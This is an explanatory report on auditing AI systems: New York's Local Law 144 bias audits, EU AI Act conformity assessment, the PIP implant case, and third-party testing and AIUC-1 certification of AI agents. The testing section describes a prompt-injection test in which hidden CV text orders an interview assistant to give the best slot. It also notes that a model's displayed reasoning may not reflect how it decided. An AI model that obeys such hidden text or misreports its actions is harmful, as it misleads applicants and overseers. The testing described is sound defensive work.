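The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, says the law covers jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to one. The law applies to screening as well as to final decisions on hiring and promotion, but not to software that searches for people who have not applied.

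The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), lists three ways to meet that condition: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

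Whether a hiring tool needs a bias audit depends on how the employer uses it. Two employers might use the same CV-screening tool. One interviews only the applicants the tool recommends, so it needs an audit. The other tells recruiters to give the recommendation the same weight as their own reading of the CV, so it does not. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

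An employer that decides it is covered has three duties.

| Duty | What the employer must do | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | Have an independent auditor calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | How the auditor samples the data and gets access to the tool |
| Published summary | Post the audit's date, data source, applicant numbers, rates and ratios in the employment section of its website, or link to them | How outsiders can find every audit, since the city keeps no central register |
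| Notice | Tell candidates who live in the city what the tool will assess and how to request a reasonable accommodation, 10 business days before using it | Whether a candidate can ask for a human review instead |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave unclear whether the auditor should examine only the tool or the whole decision process around it.

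These duties fall on employers even when a vendor supplies the tool. The CV-screening firm may commission an audit and offer it to its customers, but each customer remains responsible for having one. An auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a material financial interest in either company. DCWP does not approve auditors or publish a list of them.

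The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant. If it means one tool, using a tool for a full year without an audit could cost at most $547,500 (365 × $1,500).

### Calculating the impact ratio

The auditor compares each group with the group that the tool selects most often:

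impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose the CV-screening tool assesses 200 women and 100 men, and recommends 60 of the women and 40 of the men. The women's selection rate is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30, and the men's is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.40. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

An employer may keep using a tool whatever the audit finds, because Local Law 144 sets no passing score and does not require employers to act on the result. Other laws against discrimination still apply. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a selection rate for one group that is less than 80% of the highest group's rate suggests possible discrimination that deserves investigation, but a rate above that threshold does not prove that the tool is lawful.

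The ratio also depends on how many people the tool recommends. If it recommended 140 of the 200 women and 80 of the 100 men, the gap between the rates would still be ten percentage points, but the ratio would be 0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875. An employer that wanted a higher ratio could lower the tool's cut-off and have its recruiters reject more of the applicants instead. The auditor might never see those decisions.

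With only 300 applicants, the ratio of 0.75 could be partly due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 1.03. DCWP sets no rule on statistical significance and lets the auditor judge whether there is enough data.

Calculating ratios for sex and race combined can reveal bias that does not appear in the separate ratios. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects 20 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 20 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 30%, as do white and Black applicants, so all the separate ratios are 1.0. But the combined ratio for Black women, and for white men, is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5.

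For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), of Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But the 20 highest scorers could all be men, and if the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

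### What a good ratio can hide

An impact ratio does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for competence in English. If the app was equally wrong about everybody, its impact ratios would still be close to 1.0.

The audit need not cover age or disability either. The same article mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An auditor who did only what New York requires would not calculate a ratio for age. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) adds that the city's definition excludes weights that people set by hand, even deliberately discriminatory ones, so software with a simple age limit might not need an audit.

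Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on very few applicants is unreliable. In an audit of 5,000 applicants, this could exclude a group of 99 people. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers had omitted 20% of the ratios under this rule, and most of the omissions concerned Indigenous groups.

An employer can also rely on data pooled from several users of the same tool, provided that it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. Suppose the tool selects 5 of one employer's 50 female applicants and 20 of its 50 male applicants. The employer's own ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. If the tool selects 1,980 of 4,950 women and 1,980 of 4,950 men for the other employers in the pool, the pooled ratio is 0.397 ÷ 0.40,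 or about 0.99. The employer may publish the pooled ratio, and applicants would have no way to discover the employer's own ratio.

An auditor can do more than calculate the ratios the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) includes governance and risk assessment in its criteria for an audit under this law. But an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work.

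### How many employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching their websites and their profiles on two job sites as an applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

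The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Most of the sample also came from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and other parts of the job market may differ.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many it covered. If only 14 of the 267 employers with openings used a covered tool, all of them may have complied. If half used one, about 10% complied. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

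Many employers appear to have decided that the law did not cover them. Of the 26 that answered the emails, 23 said so, though some may not have used such tools. One company said it used them elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Another posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The published results were surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but they could not establish why.

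A rejected applicant could use a bad audit result in a lawsuit, so employers have a reason to withhold it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general. If a vendor shows an employer an impact ratio of 0.95, the employer could ask how many other audits the vendor has commissioned and what they found.

### What auditors told researchers

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues invited 42 auditors and other experts and interviewed 16 of them between July and December 2023. Most interviewees approved of the law's aims but thought it ineffective. One called it the "first pancake", which usually comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

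Many auditors had trouble getting data. Vendors often hold the records an auditor needs, but the law puts no duty on them. Some vendors refused to share the records or pointed to confidentiality agreements. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or race. DCWP forbids auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said some auditors inferred them from names anyway. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

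The rules on choosing data were loose enough that a dishonest auditor could have produced almost any result. One auditor said, "We could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that the firm would not do so. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) also lists data reliability among the law's problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's company, Eticas, built software to run the required tests.

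Auditors disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought they could advise a client on reducing bias and then audit the result, while others refused to do both. A few early audits were done in-house, on the theory that another department counted as independent, although DCWP's guidance rules out auditors who work for the employer.

Groves and colleagues also read the 46 public comments on DCWP's last draft. The department had already revised its proposal once by then, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). Vendors and hiring platforms generally found the law too broad. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the words "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use them to avoid the law's requirements, but DCWP kept the words.

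Some of the researchers belonged to groups that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral about the outcome. The interviews are still useful evidence, particularly because auditors had little to gain from describing flaws in their own work and would earn more if employers took the law seriously. However, a sample of 16 people is too small to show how common each problem was.

### Enforcement from 2023 to 2026

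DCWP relied mainly on complaints from the public. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" after auditing the first two years. The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

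DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

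In its reply, DCWP said that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. But it had received very few complaints, and the hotline for making them lost most of the test calls. Its review covered only companies that had already published something. Neither the complaints nor the review could therefore provide much information about employers that had posted nothing.

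DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly and to review audits more thoroughly. It declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the Comptroller concluded it did have that power.

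Enforcement may become stricter. Samuel Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, took over DCWP in early 2026, and the city has since given it more money and staff. His AI strategy emphasises using existing laws (The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) advised companies to prepare by listing their automated hiring tools, although much of the recent activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions. The city council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

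### Why the law achieved so little

One possible explanation is that audits cannot protect applicants from biased tools. Another is that this law was not a fair test of audits, because employers could decide that it did not apply to them.

Many audits are probably missing because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. This explanation fits the replies from the 23 employers and the auditors' reports that clients first asked whether they needed an audit at all. But it doesn't explain why some employers accepted that they were covered, paid for an audit and then hid it. Those employers had more to fear from a lawsuit than from DCWP, which was unlikely to notice that the audit was missing. A law could change that incentive without changing the audit, for example by requiring auditors to send every result to the regulator.

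The flaws in the completed audits are better evidence about auditing itself. If an auditor guesses applicants' race from their names or can't get the vendor's records, the impact ratio may be wrong however many employers the law covers. The 17 potential violations also came from companies that had published audits. Most of these flaws have remedies. Groves and colleagues recommend detailed standards for auditors, better access to data and an oversight body like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies. These reforms would make the impact ratios more reliable, but the ratios would still not measure whether a tool chooses well.

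The evidence is therefore stronger against this particular law than against bias audits in general. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that scores or ranks job seekers, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. They would also collect the audits in one place, which would at least show who had failed to publish. A 2026 Connecticut law requires employers to disclose such tools but not to audit them, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

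None of this research measured whether audits made hiring fairer. Measuring this would require callback rates from the same employers before and after an audit, including employers that stopped using their tools. The company that gave up automated screening in New York presumably went back to human recruiters. They may be more or less biased than the software, and the law does not require anyone to calculate an impact ratio for them.

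## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

New York requires an outside auditor for a narrow group of hiring tools. The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of hiring tools, along with systems for credit scoring, education, policing and many other uses, but it lets most makers assess their own systems.

Before selling an AI system that the Act classes as high-risk, the provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some systems also need an assessment by a notified body, a private assessor that an EU member state has designated for this work. The provider usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

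### Which systems need an outside assessor

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk because of how people use them. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Commission's *Article 43*, the official text on choosing a procedure, assigns them as follows:

| System | Who assesses it | Must a third party take part? |
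|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2–8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider | No |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | No |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body, or a public authority if the police or immigration services will use the system | Yes |
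| AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law | Usually, though some laws let manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess themselves |

Systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III therefore never need a third-party assessment. One of those seven areas is employment, which covers the CV-screening tool, so the firm would assess the tool itself, however many applicants it screens. Separate rules apply to the general-purpose model it is built on, including a code of practice that provides for external evaluation.

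According to the Act's recitals, lawmakers limited third-party assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the other risks AI poses. The Commission can later extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed area. The provider must then document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Employers in New York have similar discretion, but EU regulators can at least see who has used the exception. The CV-screening firm probably couldn't use the exception, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people.

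### Internal control

The Act's name for self-assessment is internal control. *Annex VI* gives the provider three tasks:

1. Verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies.
3. Verify that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

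The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Nobody outside the company has to see the documentation first, and Annex VI does not require anyone outside the product team to take part. At the CV-screening firm, the head of product could approve a version and then declare that it complies.

But a false declaration is riskier than a false claim in a brochure, because a national authority can demand the file and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a provider's duties. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a CV-screening firm with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000. How much this deters careless firms will depend on how often authorities check, as it did in New York.

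### Assessment by a notified body

A maker of face-recognition software that needed a notified body would face a more demanding procedure. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the company's quality management system and the technical documentation for each AI system. The company must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to seek out a lenient one.

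Besides reading documents, the assessor gets full access, where relevant, to the data the company used to train and test the system. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, only after all other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient.

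If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate for it. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001 certification, this procedure can therefore support a test claim about a particular product. The company must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. The notified body also carries out periodic audits and may run further tests during them.

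The 2026 amendments changed this arrangement for some systems. If a company builds both a general-purpose model and a biometric system based on it, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment the Act requires. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, but the company still pays the notified body directly.

### What the technical file contains

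Both procedures rely on the technical documentation, often called the technical file. The table follows the nine headings in the European Commission's *Annex IV* and applies them to the CV-screening tool.

| Heading | What the firm would supply | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | The tool's purpose, version, interface and instructions for employers | Description |
| 2. Design and development | The prompt and its rationale, the supplier's model, data sources, oversight and security measures | Mostly description |
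| 2(g). Testing, within heading 2 | Test methods and data, measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, logs, and dated and signed reports | **Test results** |
| 3. Performance and limits | Expected accuracy, including for particular groups of applicants, and foreseeable harms | **Test results**, with description |
| 4. Choice of measures | Why these measures of performance suit the tool | Argument |
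| 5. Risk management | How the firm identifies and reduces risks | Process document |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the tool's lifetime | Record |
| 7. Standards | Which harmonised standards the firm applied, or what it did instead | Description |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the signed declaration of conformity | The firm's own statement |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the firm will evaluate the tool in use | Plan |

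Only two of the nine headings require test results, but those results could be more informative than a New York bias audit. Heading 3 requires the tool's accuracy for each group of applicants, which an impact ratio does not show.

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum, and it leaves the provider to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The CV-screening firm could therefore accurately record a mediocre result and argue that it is good enough. An authority could disagree, but only if it asked for the file, which is not public. Employers would learn less, though the Act requires the instructions for use to state the tool's accuracy.

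The firm also needs information from the company that supplies its model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the two companies to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. It also makes breaches punishable by a fine. Small and medium-sized companies may complete parts of the file in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

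### The CE marking and harmonised standards

The CE marking is the provider's statement that its product meets the applicable EU rules. It is not a quality mark, and most products that carry it were not assessed by a notified body. When a notified body has taken part in the conformity assessment of an AI system, the body's identification number follows the marking. An employer that sees the marking without a number on a CV-screening tool can conclude that the provider carried out its own assessment.

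A provider can make its assessment easier to defend by following harmonised standards. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these at the Commission's request. The Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the law and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, regulators presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still rebut this presumption with evidence.

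The standards matter even more for makers of biometric systems, because a maker that applies them fully can assess its own system instead of using a notified body.

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the AI Act's harmonised standards, in April 2025, and had not finished when an extended one passed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The risk management standard was still a draft for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard.

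EN 18286, the first standard, covers how a provider runs its quality system. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's announcement, exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything". Following it creates no presumption that a CV-screening tool is accurate or that its training data are sound. It also cannot exempt the maker of a biometric system from using a notified body, because that exemption requires standards on the system itself.

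How much employers will be able to learn about a tool from the presumption of conformity depends on whether the remaining standards set measurable limits or let companies choose their own. Outsiders have had trouble following the development of these standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

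### When the rules apply

The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply.

| Systems | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, including hiring tools and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
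| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, the CV-screening firm does not yet have to assess its tool or produce a technical file. The amendments also moved machinery out of the main procedure, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Notified bodies that already assess other regulated products may assess the AI in them for now, if earlier checks covered the bodies' independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

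Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If the CV-screening firm starts selling its tool before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the tool only once the firm significantly changes its design. A firm that updates its software often will probably lose this exemption soon, but the firm itself first decides whether a new prompt or model counts as a significant change. It would have to make a similar decision after its first conformity assessment, because only a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment.

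### What the PIP scandal showed about quality-system audits

Notified bodies assessed medical devices long before the AI Act, and their best-known failure involved breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system. TÜV certified the system while PIP hid what it was putting into the implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards (Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*).

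Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. According to a case summary by Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, she argued that TÜV could have discovered the fraud by inspecting delivery notes and invoices.

The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the medical-device directive required of notified bodies. In February 2017 the court ruled that they had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records, but had to act once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law whether patients could sue them (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland*).

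The ruling is a reasonable reading of the directive, but it left patients with weak protection against fraud. A manufacturer that substitutes a cheaper material will try to hide the evidence from its auditor. If the auditor has to check invoices or test implants only when it already suspects a problem, it may never find anything that triggers its duty to act.

National courts disagreed about TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it, while German courts had rejected such claims (National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*). Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, an appeal court reversed the Toulon judgment in 2015, but the Court of Cassation overturned that reversal in October 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in May 2021, and litigation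 continued after that. The threat of damages is therefore an uncertain incentive for notified bodies to check manufacturers more closely.

The check that Schmitt proposed requires only simple arithmetic, so an auditor can do it without a laboratory. A manufacturer that sells 100,000 implants a year, each filled with 300 grams of silicone, needs 30 tonnes of the approved material. If its invoices show purchases of only 10 tonnes, about two-thirds of the implants must contain something else, unless it had a large stock left over. A manufacturer could forge the invoices, but the auditor could ask the supplier for its sales figures or buy implants from a hospital and test them.

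EU law now requires checks of this kind for medical devices. The Commission recommended regular unannounced audits in 2013, but Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the Schmitt ruling cast doubt on whether they were necessary. As adopted in 2017, the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the devices. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities a manufacturer bought or made match the number of finished devices.

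PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so it can't show how often quality-system audits miss ordinary mistakes. But AI companies could make the same kind of substitution more easily. A maker of face-recognition software could have a notified body assess one model and then run a cheaper one for its customers. Under Annex VII, the notified body must run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the company's tests, and convincing forged results might satisfy it. Annex VII allows further tests during later audits but does not require them, and it does not mention unannounced visits.

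A notified body could still check for a substitution by sending the same test images to the assessed model and, through an ordinary customer account, to the service that customers use. Any difference in the results would need an explanation. The CV-screening firm has no notified body to run this test, but an authority investigating the firm could compare the model named in the technical file with the one on the supplier's invoices.

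## Testing and certifying deployed AI systems

The EU's notified bodies can run their own tests on a biometric system. For most other AI products, customers depend on the vendor to commission outside tests. The tester then examines the whole application, which consists of the model, its prompt, data, connected software and safeguards.

The CV-screening firm might also sell an assistant that answers applicants' questions and can book or cancel their interviews. This assistant is an AI agent because it takes actions by itself, and its mistakes can be hard to undo. If it wrongly cancels an interview, the applicant may lose the chance of the job before anyone notices.

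### Testing one application

The tester and the firm first agree on what the assistant is for, who will use it, which data and software it can reach, and what harm it could do. The tester then writes test cases for each harm and defines what counts as a failure.

| Harm | Test case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| False information | An applicant asks about parental leave, which the employer's documents do not cover | The assistant invents a policy |
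| Data leak | An applicant asks who else has an interview on Tuesday | It names another applicant |
| Unauthorised action | An applicant asks it to cancel a rival's interview | The rival's booking disappears, whatever the assistant replies |
| Manipulation | A CV contains hidden text that orders the assistant to offer the best slot | It obeys the hidden text |

The last case is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material that the model should treat only as data.

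The firm should set a pass mark before it sees any results, so that it can't choose one it already meets. The tester then runs the cases on the exact configuration that applicants will use, and repeats each case because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An assistant that leaks data on one attempt in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single attempt, but only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row.

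Grading is easy when software can check the result, such as whether a booking has disappeared. Deciding whether an answer about parental leave is misleading takes judgment, so testers use people or a second language model as the grader. For actions, the grader should check the system's logs, not the agent's own account. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. Its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to an international body of financial regulators, similarly recommends relying on records of inputs, actions and results, because the reasoning a model displays may not be how it reached its answer.

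A useful test report describes the failures as well as counting them. An assistant that passes 990 of 1,000 tests may have made ten trivial mistakes or disclosed ten home addresses. After the firm fixes the problems, the tester reruns the whole set, because a repair can cause new failures. For example, an assistant instructed never to discuss other people might refuse to tell applicants who will interview them. The tester also needs some new cases, because engineers who have seen the old ones can correct the responses to those exact wordings without fixing the underlying weakness.

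### What testers in Singapore found hard

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot to test real AI products. IMDA reports that they paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that used generative AI.

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* states that each application had to use at least one language or multimodal model and be deployed or moving towards deployment, which excluded mere demonstrations. The testers had to run technical tests on the application rather than review procedures or test only the model. They also had to come from an organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application.

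The foundation gave two reasons for testing applications separately from models. One is context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than a company's internal help desk. The other is complexity, because an application connects the model to databases and other software, each of which can fail.

Participants also found it hard to narrow the risks and tests to a specific situation, according to TechNode Global, and the pilot's organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life. For example, a tester who knows only AI might mark a friendly question about an applicant's children as good customer service, while an employment lawyer would see possible evidence of discrimination.

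In a statement reported by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the pilot's organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results. Language models have improved a great deal since the results came out in May 2025, so testers can probably automate more of the grading now. They would still have to find out which mistakes matter to a particular employer.

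The organisers then drafted voluntary testing guidelines, which at first covered the risks of invented facts, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). The list does not include unfair decisions as a separate risk, so the CV-screening firm would have to add its own bias test. In July 2025 the organisers opened a programme in which companies test their systems against shared benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*. These benchmarks let customers compare products, but they are unlikely to include questions specific to one employer, such as those about its parental leave.

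### Interviews alongside tests

Tests can establish how the assistant behaves, but not whether applicants wanted it or whether anyone at the firm will monitor it after launch. Kim and colleagues' framework for third-party assessors adds interviews about both questions.

The assessor identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the communities that the system affects. Interviews cover every stage of the project, from the decision to use AI to monitoring after launch. The assessor also collects the data, code, models and documentation. For each subject, the assessor then grades both the process and the outcome as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading", and gives the whole system one of four overall grades:

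1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations in the industry.
3. It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The lowest grade is useful because it lets an assessor report that a company withheld too much, instead of guessing from what it disclosed. But Kim and colleagues give all subjects equal weight, so a customer would need the grade for each subject to see whether a weakness concerns testing or something less important.

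Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four people and learned that the company's leaders had pushed for the project to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The project team had not adequately consulted the intended users and ended up "building something that no one was asking for", as the tool's designer put it. An accuracy test could not have revealed this, because it measures only whether the tool tags documents correctly, not whether it is useful.

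The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Kim and colleagues interviewed seven people, including three end-users. One end-user wanted information on the system's effects but had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the project, which made it hard to reconstruct early decisions. That difficulty is one reason Kim and colleagues recommend starting an assessment before development begins.

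The trials tested only part of the framework. Kim and colleagues did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, or interview anyone seeking housing. An assessor with so little evidence would have to consider giving the lowest grade.

The researchers also interviewed six experts, most of whom found the framework sound and easy to learn. Some warned that assessors might judge the same system differently and that mistakes could be severe if the system was risky. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party assessment. The praise is weaker evidence than the problems the interviews uncovered, because the researchers found the experts through their own contacts and referrals, and the accounting firm PwC sponsors the centre that funded the work.

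### AIUC-1

In 2025, AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it covers particular agents and requires technical tests of their behaviour. *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint, lists 49 controls in six areas, though not all the controls apply to every agent.

| Area | Controls | Example for the interview assistant | Third-party tests required at least every three months |
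|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 7 | It keeps one applicant's data from another | None listed |
| Security | 9 | The firm detects attempted prompt injections | None listed, though the firm needs a programme of adversarial testing |
| Safety | 12 | It declines to give medical advice | Harmful, out-of-scope and other high-risk answers |
| Reliability | 4 | It cancels only the applicant's own interview | Invented facts and unauthorised actions |
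| Accountability | 15 | The firm has a plan for harmful failures, with a named owner | None listed |
| Society | 2 | The firm guards against use in cyberattacks | None listed |

Only five of AIUC-1's 49 controls explicitly require these recurring tests. Accountability, the largest area, consists mainly of plans, policies and records. A company can meet the two controls on society by either putting safeguards in place or documenting them. An AIUC-1 certificate therefore rests on claims about documents and controls as well as claims about tests.

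AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). AIUC looks for gaps in the client's controls, helps the client fix them, and then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, data leaks and unsafe actions. An outside auditor examines the other evidence. AIUC itself issues the certificate, according to Schellman (2026), which is one of these auditors and Sigman's employer. The certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months.

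AIUC's help may well make an agent safer, but AIUC then has to judge work it helped design. For this reason, ISO/IEC 42006 prohibits certifiers of AI management systems from advising their clients.

AIUC also authorises the auditors. Schellman became the first in February 2026, and Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, announced full accreditation in November. ANAB has accredited both firms for ISO/IEC 42001, but not for AIUC-1. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority, not an external accreditation body's.

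Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, also worries about scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose what they submit for certification. The CV-screening firm could get certification for a version of the assistant that only answers questions, then sell employers one that can also cancel interviews. Zeltser advises customers to check which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

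In October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint product with AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the product is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

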